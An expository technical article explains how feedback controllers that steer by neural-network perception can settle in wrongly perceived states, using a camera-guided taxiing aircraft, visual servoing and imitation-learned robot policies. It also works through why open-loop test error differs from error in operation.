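# How feedback control can keep a system in states where its perception is wrong

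## A control loop that steers by learned perception

A feedback controller repeatedly measures where a machine is, compares that with where it should be, and acts to close the gap. In older machines, the measurement comes from a dedicated instrument, such as a gyroscope or a wheel-speed sensor. In many newer robots, cars and aircraft, it comes from a neural network called the perception module. This network is trained to turn a camera image into a few numbers, such as the distance to the car ahead or the vehicle's offset from the middle of its lane.

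The next image such a machine receives depends on where it moved in response to the network's output for the last one. Networks of this kind are usually accurate in some positions and wrong in others. The machine's steering therefore affects how often its perception is wrong, and in bad cases the steering takes it into positions with large errors and keeps it there.

### Once round the loop

The usual small example is an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. Boeing developed an experimental system for this, TaxiNet, and several research groups have since worked with versions of it. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes a simplified setup that much later work has kept. In this setup, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing taxis at a constant 5 m/s down runway 04 of Grant County International Airport.

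The state of a system is the set of physical quantities that determine what happens next. Two are enough here: the distance $p$ from the centreline in metres, and the heading error $\theta$, the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the centreline. The camera takes an image. Software crops it, removes the colour and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels. From those 128 brightness values the network computes an estimate of the distance, $\hat p$, and of the heading error, $\hat\theta$. A one-line controller then sets the steering angle:

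$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$$

The aircraft rolls on, and the camera takes its next image from the new position. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a version in which the steering angle changes once a second and the wheelbase is 5 m. With that wheelbase, a steering angle of one degree at 5 m/s turns the nose by about one degree per second.

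Suppose the aircraft is 3 m off the centreline and points straight down the runway, and the network estimates both offset and heading correctly. The formula gives a steering angle of −2.2°. Over the next second the nose turns about 2.2° towards the centreline and the offset shrinks to about 2.9 m. The next image leads to a steering angle of only −1.2°, because the aircraft already points towards the centreline. If the network instead estimates the 3 m offset as 1 m, the first steering angle is only −0.7° and the nose turns a third as far. The aircraft then takes its next image from a position and heading that it would not have reached with a correct estimate.

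In general form, one trip round the loop is

$$\hat x = x + e(x, w), \qquad u = g(\hat x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = f(x, u)$$

where $x$ is the true state, $w$ stands for the surroundings (sun, clouds, rain, marks on the tarmac), $e$ is the perception error, $\hat x$ the estimate, $g$ the controller, $u$ the action and $f$ the physics. Writing the error as an addition gives nothing away, since any estimate is the truth plus some difference. What matters is that $e$ depends on $x$ and $w$. Putting the three equations together gives

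$$x_{\text{next}} = f\big(x,\; g(x + e(x, w))\big)$$

so the error at this step helps to choose the state, and through it the error, at the next.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write nearly the same equation for a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane and keep its distance from other vehicles. They compare it with a "perfect observer", which means $e = 0$ everywhere. Proving the car safe would then be a standard control problem, for which engineers have good tools. But the car's networks (YOLO for finding vehicles, LaneNet for lane markings) come without any error specification, and their output depends on light and weather in complicated ways.

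### Errors that come back

Random sensor noise changes from one reading to the next. If a distance sensor makes independent errors of typically 1 m, the average of 25 readings is typically off by 0.2 m, so the noise has little effect on a controller that smooths its input over time.

Perception error, by contrast, is mostly repeatable. With rare exceptions, a trained network in operation gives the same output for the same image, and the image depends on the camera's position, its direction and the light. If the network is wrong by 1 m when the aircraft is 6 m to the right with its nose turned outwards, it will be wrong by about 1 m for as long as the aircraft stays there, and again when the aircraft comes back ten minutes later. Averaging 25 frames taken there still leaves an error of about 1 m.

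In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) define the perception error as the network's output on the image of a state minus the true value. This error is a function of the state with no random term, though they remark that many of their results extend to noisy images. They also point out that such errors will not follow a bell curve, so the textbook method for optimal control under sensor noise is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

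When the aircraft is near the runway's edge and points away from the middle, little of the runway remains in the frame, which can cause perception errors. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) found unusually large errors in exactly those combinations of offset and heading. Shadows are a subtler cause of error. In the simulations in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu, et al., 2020), the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. TaxiNet's performance fluctuated over the same hours, and the fluctuations disappeared with shadows switched off in the simulator.

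Blur at speed is a matter of arithmetic. A camera whose shutter stays open for a hundredth of a second smears nearby ground by 5 cm at taxiing speed, and by 30 cm at 30 m/s, roughly motorway speed, which is more than the width of most painted lane lines. A sharp turn smears the whole frame sideways. (The taxiing example leaves this out, because its speed is constant.)

Some of the error is still random, caused by things like pixel noise, vibration or a passing bird. An established approach treats the whole error as random. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) takes this approach, modeling the perceived world as the real one plus an error term, which is described by its statistics and restricted to missed detections and measurement noise. This avoids the difficult task of describing the network. But such a model can have the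 right overall error rate without capturing where the errors happen, which matters a great deal in a feedback loop.

### What the controller can change and what it cannot

The controller acts on the error $e(x, w)$ only through $x$, which includes heading, distance and speed. If the aircraft turns its nose back, the runway re-enters the frame; if a car slows down, the blur shrinks. Some actions reduce the error more directly. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) model a rover that drives through the lunar night. Their bound on its position error grows by 0.1 m along each axis for every second in the dark and drops to zero when the rover turns on its headlights, which uses energy.

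The time of day is part of $w$, and steering cannot change it. It can have a large effect on perception accuracy. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) report in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that TaxiNet's heading estimate was accurate on 91.25% of a set of bright images and 53.87% of a set of dark ones.

The angle between the camera and the sun depends on both the sun's position and the aircraft's heading. In the late afternoon, an aircraft rolling north-east has the sun behind it and its shadow ahead, while one rolling south-west has the sun in its lens. Over a day the angle changes mostly because the sun moves, at about 15° an hour along its path. During each of Fremont and colleagues' thirty-second simulated runs, the sun moves an eighth of a degree, while the aircraft may turn by ten or twenty degrees. Within a single manoeuvre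 the sun is therefore effectively fixed, and changes in the angle come from the controller's steering.

This suggests treating the surroundings as extra components of the state that change slowly and that the action does not affect. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) does roughly this for the taxiing aircraft, adding the time of day as a parameter alongside position and heading. The slow change is worth modeling because it makes the error persist. If the light hardly changes during a run, perception keeps misreading a bad view until the aircraft moves.

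Published models differ on this point. Watson and colleagues fix a condition, bright or dark, for a stretch of time and then switch to another. Within a stretch, their model draws a new estimate at every step, based on how often the outputs for that state were right or wrong in the data. If an aircraft stays for ten steps in a state where half the images gave a wrong output, ten wrong outputs in a row have a probability of about one in a thousand in the model. But if the errors come from a lasting feature of the scene, such as a faded stretch of paint, and the data set pooled images with and without it, the true probability could be closer to one half.

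Akinwande and colleagues train their model of the camera on simulated runs in which conditions such as light stay constant, but in their proofs they let the conditions take any value in the allowed range at every step. This is a cautious assumption, because a proof that covers changing conditions also covers constant ones. However, the analysis may fail to verify a sound system because of an unrealistic sequence, such as noon, dusk and noon again within three steps.

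### Testing the module and testing the loop

An open-loop perception test scores the module on a fixed set of recorded or sampled images for which the tester knows the true state. The module's outputs are used only for scoring, so they don't affect which images it sees next. The tester thus decides in advance which states and lighting conditions occur, and in what proportions. Watson and colleagues' two percentages come from such a test, as do the error histograms that Lin and colleagues compiled from simulator images of the runway.

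A closed-loop test runs perception, controller and plant (the physical machine) together. The tester sets the starting state, the surroundings and the duration, and the loop determines the states that follow. Fremont and colleagues chose a starting position and heading, a type of cloud, an amount of rain and a time of day, then let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. In most runs they checked whether the aircraft came within 1.5 m of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stayed there. Such a test does not identify which component caused a failure, so they repeated the failed runs with the true position in place of the network's estimate, which makes $e = 0$. Every repeated run met the requirement.

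The closed-loop test also accounts for the consequences of errors, which an average error over images cannot do. Chakraborty and Bansal give the example of a fast drone, for which the same prediction error is far worse near a wall than in an empty hallway.

The two tests can give sharply different results for the same system, as Malili (2026) found with simulated robot arms in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*. The arms' policies learned to handle objects by imitating human demonstrations, and Malili trained some of them with random errors added to the recorded object position. The open-loop probe took recorded states, shifted the reported object position by 5 mm either way, and measured how much the arm's action changed. Policies trained on noisy positions reacted weakly. On a task with a can, one type of policy trained with 12 mm of noise reacted about a quarter as strongly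 as its counterpart trained on clean data. This looks like useful protection against perception error.

Malili then let the policies run with a constant error of 10 mm in the reported position. In all 15 policies that qualified for the comparison, the arm's aim shifted by more than the open-loop figure implied, and in 8 of them it followed the false position fully or almost fully. This happens because the policy learns from demonstrations in which a human steers towards the real object, so it learns to use the arm's own position as evidence of where the object is. In operation, the policy itself has moved the arm based on its earlier readings, so the arm's position carries the old error forward. These results come from simulations with artificial errors that are the same everywhere in the workspace. Malili names errors that vary with viewpoint as the realistic case, and with those the arm's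 movement also changes the error.

If perception error is the same in every state, or small in every state the machine can reach, the controller makes no difference to how often perception is wrong, and an open-loop score is a fair guide. Otherwise, the frequency of errors in operation depends on how often each state occurs while that controller runs (the visitation distribution), so a module that fails on one test image in a hundred could fail almost never or almost all the time. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (2026) calls the loss of performance "Action Error" when it arises because a network trained offline changes the distribution of states once it runs in the loop.

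A safety proof has to cover every state the loop can reach, but the reachable states depend on the perception errors, which depend on the states. Dean and colleagues, for instance, can bound the error only near the training data, so their guarantee needs a controller that provably keeps the machine close to that data.

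## How feedback holds a system in a wrongly perceived state

The controller in the taxiing example has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it acts on the estimate and stops correcting when the estimate reaches the target. Engineers call this approach certainty equivalence. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) describes a controller of this kind as one that "treats the learned perception map as if it is true". If the estimate also reaches the target when the aircraft is in some wrong position, the aircraft can come to rest there. It then stays there, because each new image produces the same estimate.

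### Resting points

The mechanism is easiest to see with a single number, the aircraft's offset $x$ from the centreline in metres, positive to the right. At each step the controller removes a fraction $k$, the gain, of the estimated offset:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x - k\,\big(x + e(x)\big)$$

The aircraft stops moving sideways when the correction is zero, which happens at any offset $x^*$ with

$$x^* + e(x^*) = 0$$

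With perfect perception, the only solution is zero offset, but an imperfect network creates another solution wherever its error cancels the offset. Control theorists call a resting point other than the target a spurious equilibrium.

A resting point matters in practice only if the aircraft returns to it after a small push. Suppose a gust moves the aircraft by a small distance $\delta$ away from $x^*$. The error there is about $e(x^*) + e'(x^*)\,\delta$, where $e'$ is the slope of the error, and putting this into the equation gives

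$$\delta_{\text{next}} = \big[1 - k\,(1 + e'(x^*))\big]\,\delta$$

The deviation dies out if the factor in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, which means

$$0 < k\,\big(1 + e'(x^*)\big) < 2$$

$1 + e'$ is the slope of the estimate, meaning how much the reading rises for each metre the true offset rises. The lower limit requires the slope to be positive, so that the reading has the right sign on either side of the resting point. The upper limit rules out overshoot. With a gain of 0.5 and a reading that rises by 5 m per true metre, each correction multiplies the deviation by −1.5, so a deviation of 10 cm becomes 15 cm on the other side, then 22.5 cm on the original side.

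Leaving out the heading makes the algebra short, but it doesn't create the effect. In the full steering law, $\phi = -0.74\,\hat p - 0.44\,\hat\theta$, the aircraft holds a constant offset only if its true heading error is zero and the steering angle is zero too. If the network misreads the offset by $e_p$ and the heading by $e_\theta$, this happens at

$$p^* = -e_p - 0.59\,e_\theta$$

A heading estimate that is 5° off in the same direction in every image holds the aircraft about 3 m to one side of the correct line, even if the network measures the aircraft's offset from that line perfectly. With one steering decision a second, deviations from the wrong line shrink by a little under a quarter each second, the same rate as they would around the correct line.

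### A side marking taken for the centreline

Now let the gain be 0.1, and let a painted marking run parallel to the centreline, 2 m to its right. When the true offset is between 1 and 3 m, edges included, the network mistakes the marking for the centreline and reports the distance to the marking, $x - 2$. The error is −2 in this band and 0 everywhere else. (The numbers are invented, but Chakraborty and Bansal found TaxiNet steering towards a runway side strip that it had confused with the centreline.)

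An aircraft that starts 5 m out moves correctly at first, to 4.5, 4.05, 3.65, 3.28 and 2.95 m. At 2.95 m it is in the band, and the network outputs 0.95 m instead, so the controller moves the aircraft by less than 10 cm rather than nearly 30. From then on, the distance to the marking shrinks by a tenth at each step. The aircraft is at 2.20 m after fifteen steps and at 2.02 m after another twenty. The network's output is now almost exactly zero and the steering is almost straight, so a log of the outputs looks like a very good run.

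The stability condition holds easily. The error is constant for positions near 2 m, so its slope is zero and $k(1 + e')$ is 0.1. The marking also draws in aircraft that start on its centreline side. An aircraft that starts at 1.2 m gets a reading of −0.8 m and steers away from the centreline, towards the marking. Every aircraft that starts at 1 m or beyond ends at 2 m.

A higher gain would let some runs jump over the band. With a gain of 0.7, an aircraft 3.2 m from the centreline moves to 0.96 m in one step and then continues to the centreline, but one at 5 m moves to 1.5 m and gets stuck. Jumping the band takes a gain of at least two thirds, and no sensible steering law corrects that abruptly.

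One might expect wind and bumps to shake the aircraft loose. Add a disturbance $d$ of at most 0.1 m in either direction at each step. Inside the band the equation becomes

$$x_{\text{next}} - 2 = 0.9\,(x - 2) + d$$

If the aircraft is at most 1 m from the marking, then after the next step it is at most $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$ m from it. The same argument applies to every later step, so no sequence of such disturbances can move the aircraft out of the band. The band is therefore an invariant set, which is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside.

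Invariant sets are normally desirable. Miao and colleagues start from a set of safe states in which a controller with perfect perception can keep the car forever, and they try to preserve that property when the perception is a neural network. The example also has such a set: from within 1 m of the centreline, disturbances of up to 0.1 m can't carry the aircraft into the band. But it has a second invariant set around the wrong line, and the starting position alone determines which line the aircraft follows.

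For a band that reaches a distance $h$ to each side of the resting point, the largest disturbance that can never free the aircraft is $k \times h$. Larger disturbances may free it, depending on chance. Pushes of 0.2 m free an aircraft that starts at 2 m if seven in a row go the same way. If the gain is doubled to 0.2, pushes of that size can never free it. This is a problem for the designer, because engineers raise the gain to make gusts move the aircraft less, and the higher gain does this just as well around the marking as around the centreline.

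### Other errors in the same band

The marking is only one way the reading can be wrong between 1 and 3 m. The table gives the true offset in metres for runs that start at 5 m with the same gain and no disturbances, using five different readings inside this band. Outside the band every reading is correct, so the runs are identical for the first five steps.

| Reading between 1 and 3 m | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 60 |
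|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (correct) | 2.95 | 1.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| $x - 2$ (the marking) | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.20 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| $x + 2$ | 2.95 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| $0.2x$ | 2.95 | 2.67 | 2.18 | 1.46 | 0.89 |
| $-x$ | 2.95 | 3.18 | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.03 |

The reading $x + 2$ has an error of the same size as the marking, with the opposite sign. The resting-point equation gives −2 m, which is outside the band, so the aircraft cannot come to rest inside it. An aircraft that enters just under 3 m gets shrinking corrections, starting with 0.5 m and 0.45 m, and leaves after five steps with wrong readings. With correct readings the crossing takes 11 steps, so the error gets the aircraft out of the bad region faster, but with larger corrections.

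With the reading $0.2x$, the network correctly places the aircraft to the right of the centreline, but at only a fifth of the true distance. Again there is no resting point in the band, so the aircraft gets through. But the effective gain has dropped from 0.1 to 0.02, and crossing from 3 m to 1 m takes 55 steps. At one step a second and 5 m/s, that is 275 m of runway, compared with 55 m for correct readings. A steady crosswind also has more effect. If it pushes the aircraft 5 cm to the right each step, it balances the weaker correction at 2.5 m, and the aircraft stays there. With correct readings, the same wind would hold it only half a metre off the centreline.

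When the reading has the wrong sign, $-x$, the controller pushes the aircraft outwards by a tenth of its offset at each step. At 3 m the aircraft leaves the band, the readings become correct, and the controller brings it back in. The aircraft then keeps crossing the edge, moving between about 2.7 and 3.3 m, and gets a wrong reading on roughly every second step. If the sign stayed wrong all the way out, the aircraft would keep moving outwards, and from 1.5 m it would take 20 steps to reach 10 m, where Chakraborty and Bansal count it as off the runway.

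An open-loop test would measure an average error of 2 m over the band for both $x - 2$ and $x + 2$, yet one keeps the aircraft from ever returning and the other makes it return faster. The outcome depends on the sign and slope of the error and on the gain.

The size of the perception error does limit how far from the centreline the aircraft can come to rest, because the offset and the error cancel at a resting point. If the error never exceeded half a metre anywhere, no spurious equilibrium could lie more than half a metre out, whatever the error's signs and slopes. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* gives a guarantee of this type. It turns a bound on the perception error throughout a region around the target into a bound on the performance lost by trusting the estimate, which grows with the loop's sensitivity to measurement noise. The error bound is hard to establish because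 it must hold throughout the region, and a low average error over a test set does little to rule out a large error on some 2 m stretch of runway.

### Errors correlated through the state

Inside the marking's band, the distance to the marking follows a first-order autoregression, $x_{\text{next}} - 2 = 0.9(x - 2) + d$. If the disturbances $d$ are random and independent, the correlation between positions $n$ steps apart is $0.9^n$, which is 0.35 after ten steps. With a gain of 0.5, the coefficient would be 0.5 and the correlation after ten steps would be about 0.001. The controller's gain therefore determines how long the position stays correlated with its earlier values.

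The perception error is a function of the state, so it has this memory too. In the example, the error is even more persistent because it is −2 everywhere in the band. Disturbances can make the aircraft jitter around 2 m, but the error doesn't change until the aircraft leaves the band.

A model that samples the error independently at every step loses this memory, which changes where the simulated aircraft ends up under feedback control. Suppose the side marking runs along only half of the runway's length, and the model estimates the probability of an error from images of both halves. The simulated aircraft then drifts, with some jitter, towards a line 1 m from the centreline and leaves the band within a few dozen steps. The real aircraft passes through the band unaffected where there is no marking, and stays in it for as long as the marking lasts where there is one.

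Watson and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping separate odds for each environment condition. They combine the odds for one condition with the controller and a discretised model of the aircraft's motion into a Markov chain, a list of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. The chain is built with a failure state that it can't leave. The band would show up as a second group of states with no way out, but only if someone had thought to list "marking present" among the conditions.

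*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) instead includes the persistence in the error model itself. It describes the errors of a car's sensing and perception with a statistical model that has a time component and accounts for zones around the car and conditions such as light intensity or fog density. This is more realistic than independent noise. But if engineers fit the time component to recorded drives, the result depends partly on how the recorded driver drove, and it may not hold under a different controller. In the example, with the same network and the same paint, the offset readings would have a memory of about ten steps at a gain of 0.1 and one or two steps at a gain of 0.5.

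Glare can produce the same coupling without any misleading object in the image. Suppose a low sun washes out the image whenever the camera points within 10° of it. The sun takes over an hour to cross that 20° zone, so an aircraft can leave it sooner only by turning. If the runway points towards the sun, a controller that works well holds the heading and so keeps the camera in the glare.

The aircraft's path then depends on what the network outputs for a washed-out image. A plausible guess is that it outputs values near the average offset and heading in its training data, so roughly zero for both. The steering angle is then zero too. If the nose happens to point 3° away from the runway's direction, the aircraft keeps that heading, drifts sideways at 0.26 m/s, and is 10 m from the centreline after 38 seconds. The sun has hardly moved in that time, so the image is as washed out as before.

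A constant reading is the borderline case of the stability condition. Its slope is zero, so $k(1 + e')$ is zero, and the controller neither pulls the aircraft towards any state nor pushes it away. In the one-number model with a constant reading between 1 and 3 m, random pushes of 0.1 m to the left or right would take about a hundred steps to move the aircraft from the middle of that range to its edge, whereas with the marking they would never move it that far.

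Feedback can also shorten a perception error. In Miao and colleagues' simulations of fog and rain, the car's detector sometimes missed a vehicle ahead. A cruise controller speeds up when the detector reports no vehicle. As the gap closes, the vehicle appears larger in the image and the detector is more likely to find it, though perhaps not in time.

### Small errors behind an obstacle

In the examples so far, the distance between the spurious equilibrium and the target is no larger than the perception error, so small errors do little harm. This no longer holds when the controller has an equilibrium in the wrong place even without perception error.

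*Data-Assisted Vision-Based Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (Murillo-González and Poveda, 2022) studies a robot that drives to a target past an obstacle and gets its position from a convolutional network. A popular controller for this task defines a landscape over the floor, with a peak at the target and a pit at the obstacle, and always moves the robot uphill. On the far side of the obstacle from the target, the pull toward the target and the push away from the obstacle cancel at one point. With accurate perception this point hardly matters, because the balance is unstable: any small drift to the left or right grows, and the robot goes around the obstacle on that side.

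A perception error can reverse this. Let $y$ be the sideways distance from the dividing line between left and right, and let the controller push the robot away from the line by a tenth of the estimate:

$$y_{\text{next}} = y + 0.1\,\big(y + e(y)\big)$$

When the network's estimate is correct, the robot's offset $y$ from the line grows by 10% a step. Suppose that within 1 cm of the line the network places the robot on the wrong side, so that the estimate is $-y$. Then the error is at most 2 cm, and $y$ shrinks by 10% a step, so the controller steers the robot back to the line each time it drifts off. A zone 1 mm wide on each side would also keep the robot near the line, with an error of at most 2 mm.

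Murillo-González and Poveda prove the general version. However small the error is allowed to be, some error signals within that limit keep the robot near the dividing line, where a controller with a smooth landscape can't settle on a side. For such landscapes, someone could even design a signal that makes the spurious equilibrium stable. Their solution is a controller that switches between two landscapes and stays with each one for a while.

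The result shows that errors could hold the robot in place, but the signals in the proof are chosen to do this, and no one has shown that trained networks tend to reverse their sign at the required point. The trap is also weak. By the $k \times h$ rule, the 1 cm zone can't hold the robot against bumps of more than 1 mm a step, so on a real floor the robot would more likely hesitate behind the obstacle than stay there.

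### Local minima in visual servoing

Roboticists met this problem long before they put neural networks in the loop. In visual servoing, a camera on a robot arm compares the current image with a stored image taken from the desired pose (position and orientation), and the arm moves to reduce the difference. The classic version tracks a few points, such as the four corners of a square. Let $s$ be the list of their image coordinates and $s^*$ the same list in the stored image. The camera's velocity is

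$$v = -\lambda\, L^{+}\,(s - s^*)$$

where $\lambda$ is the gain and the matrix $L$ describes how the coordinates change as the camera moves. $L^{+}$ is an approximate inverse, which translates a desired change in the image back into a camera motion.

*Potential problems of stability and convergence in image-based and position-based visual servoing* (Chaumette, 1998) drew attention to cases in which this goes wrong. The handbook chapter *Visual Servoing* (Chaumette, Hutchinson and Corke, 2016) explains several of them, which can be grouped by the number of points.

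A camera can move in six ways (three shifts and three rotations), and three image points give six coordinates, just enough to control them. But four different camera poses produce the same six coordinates, so the poses can't be distinguished even with accurate measurements. In three of these poses the camera is in the wrong place, but the error $s - s^*$ is zero, so the velocity is zero and the camera stays there. This is a spurious equilibrium of the same kind as the side marking.

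The usual remedy is to track more points, which removes the ambiguity but causes a different problem. Four points give eight coordinates for six possible motions, so some combinations of coordinate changes correspond to no camera motion, and $L^{+}$ turns them into a velocity of zero. If the remaining difference $s - s^*$ is one of these combinations, the arm stops although the images visibly differ. This is called a local minimum. *MPPI-VS* (2021) uses it as a criterion for scoring simulated runs, defining it as a state where the camera's velocity is zero but its pose is not the desired one.

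In one simulation by Chaumette and colleagues, all eight coordinate differences shrink smoothly and at the same rate, and the points move in straight lines across the image. The control seems to work very well until it stops with small differences left over and the camera far from where it should be. A monitor could detect this failure, unlike the one at the side marking, because the measured difference isn't zero.

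If the camera only has to rotate by 180° about its viewing axis, the control law moves each corner of the square in a straight line through the centre to the opposite corner. All four corners therefore move toward the centre together. Backing the camera away produces the same motion, so the control law commands a retreat and no rotation.

In the one-number example, the slope $1 + e'$ had to be positive. The many-dimensional version of this condition is that the matrix product $L L^{+}$ be positive definite, which would guarantee convergence from every starting pose. With more than six coordinates it can't be positive definite, so Chaumette and colleagues can prove convergence only from poses near the goal. They call the size of this region an open question, though in practice it is surprisingly large. Malis and Chaumette report in *Improvements in the Stability Analysis of Model-Free Visual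 Servoing Methods* that, for some other servoing schemes, one can calculate exactly how much camera calibration error the loop tolerates. A similar calculation would be useful for a neural network, but it is possible for calibration error because that error has a simple known form.

A robot arm guided by a camera can still get stuck in a local minimum when it uses the whole image instead of a few points. *Direct Visual Servoing Based on Discrete Orthogonal Moments* (2023) summarises the image as a set of numbers whose order sets how much fine detail they capture. Raising the order made the final result more accurate but slowed convergence, and with too high an order the arm could get stuck. *A Novel Feedforward Youla Parameterization Method for Avoiding Local Minima* (2025) still calls local minima a fundamental challenge for servoing with two cameras, for the same reason, that there are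 more image constraints than ways to move.

### Policies that stop moving

Many newer robots have no separate estimate to compare with the truth. Instead, a single network, the policy, learns from human demonstrations to map images directly to actions. The resting-point argument still applies, because if the policy's action in some state is "stay" and the next image looks the same, the robot stays.

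*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) named one such state in self-driving the inertia problem. In recorded human driving, a car that is stopped at one moment, for instance at a red light, is nearly always stopped at the next. A policy trained on these recordings learns to associate low speed with no acceleration, so it stops too often and has trouble starting again. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) likewise describes a car that halts and stays put when its speed comes close to zero. The policy's decision not to accelerate keeps the car at zero speed, which leads the policy to make the same decision again.

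Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, tested this on a low-cost physical arm that had to put a ball in a basket. One type of policy failed to start moving in 106 of 110 episodes. Its demonstrations began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds, before the human operator moved. Cowling cut out these pauses and retrained the policy on otherwise identical data, and it then failed to start in only 15 of 150 episodes. Because only the pauses changed, this is good evidence that they caused the failure. In the starting pose, the images didn't show whether the pause was over, and in most of the training examples with that view the arm was waiting.

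In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied idling, when a robot stops in the middle of a task. Idling occurred in 84.9% of their main policy's failed episodes in simulated two-armed tasks, and in 90% of the failures when a real robot hand had to plug in a connector. The policy's proposed actions varied about a sixth as much in idle states as elsewhere, so the robot was stuck repeating one ineffective action, not switching between plans.

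The real robot's training data contained no pauses, so Cowling's explanation doesn't apply to it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the shift from simulation to reality may be responsible, or that the robot can't distinguish neighbouring states from its sensor readings, which would make the idling a perception problem. To test how hard it was for the robot to leave these states, they pushed its arm a little way back towards the starting position whenever it idled. On the connector task this raised the success rate by 15 to 35 percentage points, in 20 trials per method. In the simulated tasks the average gain was only 4.4 points, so the push turned few failures into successes, even though most of them involved idling.

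Friction increases the number of states in which a system can get stuck. *STEP* (2026) reports that real robots can enter an "execution deadlock", in which the commanded actions barely change and are too weak to overcome static friction in the joints. In the one-number model, if corrections below 2 cm had no effect, then with a gain of 0.1 the machine would stop at any reading below 20 cm in either direction. It could then rest anywhere in a strip 40 cm wide, instead of at a single point.

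The most direct measurement of how long a policy stays stuck is in *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 500 states in which one of two general-purpose policies had made no progress for 320 steps of a simulated kitchen task. They reset the simulator to each state and let the same policy continue several times with fresh randomness. Under the original instruction, 97% of the continuations made no progress in another 320 steps. The states came from failed runs, which over-represents states that are hard to escape, but even so the policy's own randomness almost never got it out.

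Tao and colleagues then changed only the instruction, from the whole task to the correct next step, such as turning on a particular burner. This raised the rate of completed steps by 10.5 percentage points to about 13%, 4.6 times the original rate, while a paraphrase of the original instruction made no clear difference. The cameras and the robot's position were the same, so the policy was stuck partly because of its choice of what to do next. Even when given the correct next step, it stayed stuck in most of these states.

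## Why the states in a test set differ from the states in operation

A robot that stays stuck for 320 steps records 320 nearly identical images of one situation. The test set for its perception module may contain that situation once or not at all. A test score is an average over states, so it depends on both how often each state occurs in the test set and how wrong the perception module is in that state.

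### Two averages of one error

Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss in state $x$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the module's output is there. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong reading and 0 for a correct one. If state $x$ makes up a fraction $q(x)$ of the test set, the open-loop error is

$$E_{\text{test}} = \sum_x q(x)\,\ell(x)$$

In operation, the loop itself determines the weights. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write $d_\pi^t(x)$ for the probability that a machine under policy $\pi$ is in state $x$ at step $t$, and average this over a run of $T$ steps:

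$$d_\pi(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t(x), \qquad E_{\text{op}} = \sum_x d_\pi(x)\,\ell(x)$$

The average $d_\pi$ is the visitation distribution, and $E_{\text{op}}$ is the error in operation. Here $\pi$ covers the perception module and the controller together, because both affect where the machine goes. (For a continuous quantity such as the offset, the sums become integrals.)

The two errors differ by $\sum_x (d_\pi(x) - q(x))\,\ell(x)$. This is largest when the loss is 1 in every state that is more common in operation than in the test set, and 0 everywhere else. Therefore

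$$|E_{\text{op}} - E_{\text{test}}| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |d_\pi(x) - q(x)|$$

The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no states in common.

Suppose the test images come from runs in which the offset from the centreline is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and stronger wind in operation raises the standard deviation to 0.6 m. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.09, so the share of wrong readings can rise by at most about 9 percentage points, whatever errors the module makes. In the side-marking example, where the network mistakes the marking for the centreline at offsets between 1 and 3 m, the share rises from 2.3% to 4.8%.

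The bound is useless when the distance is close to 1, because it then allows any error rate. Long runs make this likely. Ross and colleagues compare a learned policy with a mixture that hands control to an expert with probability $\beta$ at each step. The expert acts at least once in $T$ steps with probability at most $T\beta$, so the total variation distance between the two policies' state distributions is at most $T\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1% and a run of 100 steps, that limit is 1. Computing the distance also requires $d_\pi$, which normally means running the loop, and an engineer who can run the loop and knows the true states can measure the operational error directly.

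### The side marking in numbers

Suppose the test images come from good centreline tracking, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. The band of wrong readings begins two standard deviations from the centreline, so 2.3% of the images contain the error. A more careful tester might sample the runway evenly, from 4 m left of the centreline to 4 m right. The band covers 2 m of these 8 m, so 25% of the images would contain the error. The error is 2 m throughout the band, so the mean error across all the images would be 0.5 m.

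Suppose the loop is now closed, with a gain of 0.1 and no disturbances, and runs start evenly over the same 8 m. Every run that starts 1 m or more to the right ends at the marking. These starting positions cover 3 m of the 8 m, so they account for 37.5% of runs. A run that starts at 4 m gets three correct readings first, but once an aircraft is in the band, its readings are wrong at every step. The long-run mean error is 0.75 m, 50% higher than in the survey.

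If the sign is flipped, so that the reading in the band is $x + 2$, the survey still gives 25% and 0.5 m, but in closed loop every aircraft leaves the band and the long-run error is zero.

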